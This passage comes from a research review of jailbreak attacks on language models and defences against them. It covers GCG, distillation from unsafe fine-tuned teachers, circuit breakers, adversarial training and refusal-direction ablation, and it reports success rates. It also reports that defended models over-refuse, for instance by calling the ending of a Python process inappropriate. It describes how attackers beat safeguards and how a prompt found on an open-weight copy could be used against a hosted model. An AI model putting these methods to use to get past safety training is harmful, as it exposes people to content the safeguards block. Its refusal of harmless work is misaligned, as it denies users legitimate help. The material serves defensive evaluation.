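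A second objection was that the testers had chosen the alternative opening by trying several on a single request, then reported the result on that same request. Thompson replied that it was only the fourth opening he had tried, so finding one was easy. Both points are fair. One success shows that a weakness exists, but not how often the attack would work on other requests.

The same critic thought a single break was the wrong thing to measure. If circuit breakers made an attacker run GCG four times as often for each success, the critic would count that as a very strong result. A little evidence comes from Hughes, who discussed an attack that retries random variations of a request and reported that circuit breakers somewhat changed the rate at which success grows with the number of attempts. If a defence leaves this rate unchanged, the attacker needs a fixed multiple of the original attempts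 to reach any given success rate, but if it slows the growth, that multiple increases as the attacker aims for a higher success rate.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attack needs to reach a 50% chance of harm. GCG needed about 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the half-billion-parameter version, while another attack, JailBroken, needed only 2.7 times as much. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, and each run takes correspondingly more computation, so much of GCG's increase may come from running a larger model rather than from greater resistance. The measure is still more informative than a single success, but it depends on the attack as much as a success rate does.

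### What a test with fixed openings misses

Two later re-evaluations support the view that the original figures were too favourable. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) tested attacks that replace the prompt's tokens with arbitrary vectors. The original evaluation reported success rates of 9.6% for these attacks on the defended Llama-3 and 15.7% on a defended Mistral model. Schwinn and Geisler reached 51.7% and 57.2% with one answer per prompt, and 100% on both models when they allowed 20 answers and counted a single harmful one as a success. They consider the attack unrealistic for closed models, because users can't type such vectors. They still recommend it as a sanity check, because their version also broke three undefended models every time, so a defence that seems to withstand it should be treated with suspicion.

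In the other re-evaluation, which used real text, Geisler and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers. They first used a fixed agreeable opening as the target, then their own objective, which rewards harmfulness in the victim's answers. Circuit breakers cut the success rate from 35% to 2% with the fixed opening, a reduction of 94%, and from 73% to 23% with the other objective, a reduction of 68%. The test with the fixed opening therefore made circuit breakers look much closer to a complete defence.

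The gap widened when the search started from harmful answers that had already worked on the undefended model. It then succeeded on 50% of the requests on which GCG had broken the undefended model. Fixed openings selected by Zhu and colleagues' method reached 14%. The defended model often stuttered late in its answers, so some of the successes may have been of limited use to an attacker.

These results suggest a general problem with testing against fixed openings. If every published attack tries to make the model begin with "Sure, here is", a developer can do well on the standard tests by making that phrase very hard to force, even though other ways of getting the same answer still work. A team that compares several versions of a defence and keeps the one with the lowest GCG score will drift towards this without intending to.

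A fairer test would therefore use a target that depends on the victim model. An unsafe fine-tune of that model supplies such a target, and Ben-Tov and Sharif's controlled comparison found that these targets improved an otherwise unchanged attack. The improvement should be greatest against a defence that has learned the usual openings, but this still needs testing because their comparison used an ordinary safety-tuned model.

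Developers are well placed to run this test because those that keep a helpful-only model can use it as the teacher for output matching, without training another. Activation matching would need a separate teacher, because a helpful-only model would normally differ from the final product in the later layers too. Developers can make that teacher with little compute by fine-tuning only the early layers of the victim, as Thompson and Sklar did.

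Finding a working prompt proves there is a weakness, but a failed search may only mean that the search was too weak or too short.

### Training against the attacks

The most direct defence is to run an attack during training and teach the model to refuse the prompts it finds. R2D2, from 2024, did this with GCG. In Zou and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded against an R2D2 version of Mistral-7B 7.8% of the time, less often than against the version with circuit breakers. The R2D2 model was much less resistant to two other attacks. PAIR, which rewrites the prompt, succeeded 59.9% of the time, and supplying the opening of the reply worked 46.9% of the time. The model also scored 6.0 out of 10 for conversation, against 7.6 for the standard Mistral chat model, although their training differed in other respects too.

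Searching for prompts during training is slow. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed the activations instead. For each harmful request, an inner search finds small vectors that make a harmful answer likely when added to the residual stream at four layers. The model then learns to refuse despite them. Since the vectors can take any value within a size limit, gradient descent finds them quickly. On Llama-2-7B, this training matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, using less than 1/700 as many model passes.

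On Llama-3-8B, the defence cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, and the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply from 48.8% to 6.8%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In principle, this defence is the most relevant to activation matching, because a prompt that moves the victim's activations towards an unsafe teacher's has the same effect as perturbing them. But the prompt may move them further than the training allowed for, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test that attack.

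Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that existing adversarial training covers too little of natural language. A model may resist an optimized string but still answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to generate prompts that could plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. They trained on 1,600 of these prompts and also perturbed the prompts' token vectors.

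DAT teaches the model a set refusal, which can be bypassed by starting the model's answer for it. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) asked a DAT-trained model for 100,000 answers to harmful requests, and 99.7% of them were identical. When they supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the direct refusals disappeared, and the model mostly produced broken text but sometimes complied.

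Their own method resembles distillation-based jailbreaking in reverse. The student is the model under attack, and the teacher is the same model given the plain request, which it refuses. The student writes an answer to the attack prompt, and training moves its probabilities at each token closer to the teacher's. Unlike the jailbreak, this method changes the model's weights and leaves the prompt fixed. Because the student writes the answer, training covers compliant openings that would never appear in a prewritten refusal.

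Let $r(w)$ be the chance that a model eventually refuses after it has written the opening $w$. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that

$$|r_{\text{student}}(w) - r_{\text{teacher}}(w)| \le \sqrt{K(w)/2},$$

where $K(w)$ is the KL divergence from student to teacher over everything that could follow $w$. If the teacher recovers 90% of the time and the divergence is 0.02, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. At a divergence of 2, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The actual training only approximates this divergence, and a teacher that seldom recovers would be a poor model to copy.

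They also compared the defences in a common setup. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. "Any attack" is the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of the five attacks succeeded, and the last column is the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Plain request, repeated | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless questions answered |
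|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 70 | 100 | 37 | 99 | 100 | 80 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 48 | 59 | 14 | 92 | 98 | 79 |
| Latent adversarial training | 11 | 56 | 0 | 4 | 92 | 96 | 53 |
| DAT | 2 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 47 | 42 |
| Self-distillation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 44 |

Circuit breakers stopped GCG completely, but at least one of the five attacks succeeded on 98 of the 100 requests. Testing with GCG alone would have ranked them joint first among the defences instead of last. Errors in judging so many attempts may have inflated the high figures somewhat.

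Two entries make their defences look better than they are. The training for self-distillation included fresh examples of every attack in the table, although with different requests, so its 8% does not measure how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. The training for circuit breakers included XSTest itself, which probably explains why they appear not to increase refusals of harmless questions there, although OR-Bench showed a large increase.

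The other three defences left the model answering only about half of the harmless questions. The loss was worse on Qwen2.5-14B, where self-distillation reduced the share from 84% to 31%. One of its answers described ending a Python process as inappropriate before explaining how to do it. A version of Llama-3 trained for one round answered none of the harmless questions when its training lacked a separate part to keep its behaviour on ordinary prompts steady.

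None of the attacks in the table used an unsafe teacher, and none of these defences trained on prompts from a distillation search. Thompson's suggestion that such prompts could make good training material therefore remains untested.

### Making refusal harder to remove

Other researchers have tried to protect refusal inside the model by spreading it over more directions. One way is to vary the wording of the refusals in the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* explains why this might work with a quantity called stable rank, which roughly counts how many directions a set of vectors uses. For the first words of the training refusals, it equals

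$$\frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. If every refusal starts with "I", the stable rank is 1. With four equally common first words, it is 4. The paper's tests, on a model with a billion parameters, fit this explanation.

In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) fine-tuned a model to bring together its average activations on harmful and harmless requests, since the difference between them is the refusal direction. They also distilled the original model's output probabilities into the new one so that it would keep refusing the right requests. Then they deleted directions one at a time, recalculating the direction after each deletion, until the model refused clearly fewer than 30% of harmful requests.

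On Llama-3.2-1B, the original model gave way after 4 deletions and the trained one after 11. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests (3.6%, compared with 7.8% for the original) and kept its general abilities. But the deletion procedure had skipped the last fifth of the layers, as the standard version does. When Merchan and colleagues included those layers, the trained model gave way after 3 deletions, while the original still had not after all 20. On a small Qwen model, the trained version gave way after one deletion and the original after two.

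Merchan and colleagues conclude that the training had probably moved the refusal information towards layers the attack didn't cover. The defence looked strong against the exact procedure used in its training, which is the same problem as testing with a fixed opening.

ReFAT trains the model to refuse while the refusal direction is missing. It held up better than the defence it was compared with against an attack that learned which directions to delete, but it refused more than 20% of harmless requests. In a separate experiment, adding distillation to this training cut refusals of harmless requests from 27.2% to 1.6% but lowered the MMLU score from 45.4% to 42.2%.

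Even a defence that fully blocked abliteration would have a limited effect on distillation-based jailbreaking, because an experimenter could make the teacher by fine-tuning instead. Neither study tested whether spreading refusal over many directions also makes it harder to overcome with a prompt.

### How far the threat reaches

The search requires the victim model's weights. Anyone can run it on an open-weight model, but fine-tuning the refusals away is easier. The attack is most useful when someone else hosts an open-weight model and users can only send it text. An attacker could find a prompt using a downloaded copy and use it on the hosted one.

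The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. An outsider attacking a closed model would have to rely on prompts transferring from an open model, and in most tests so far they have transferred poorly. Only the developer, anyone the developer gives access to, and anyone who steals the weights can attack a closed model directly.

Many services also run separate filters that check the user's message or the model's answer. The distillation objective compares the victim only with its teacher, so a prompt that scores perfectly may still lead to an answer that a filter blocks. Zou and colleagues tried a related safeguard, a small classifier that monitors the model's activations as it generates an answer and stops it if they look harmful. Against attackers who didn't know about the classifier, it reduced the average attack success rate on Llama-3 from 32.6% to 6.8% without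 changing the model's weights, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. A developer therefore needs to test both the model alone and the whole service, because the service may block harmful answers that the model produces.
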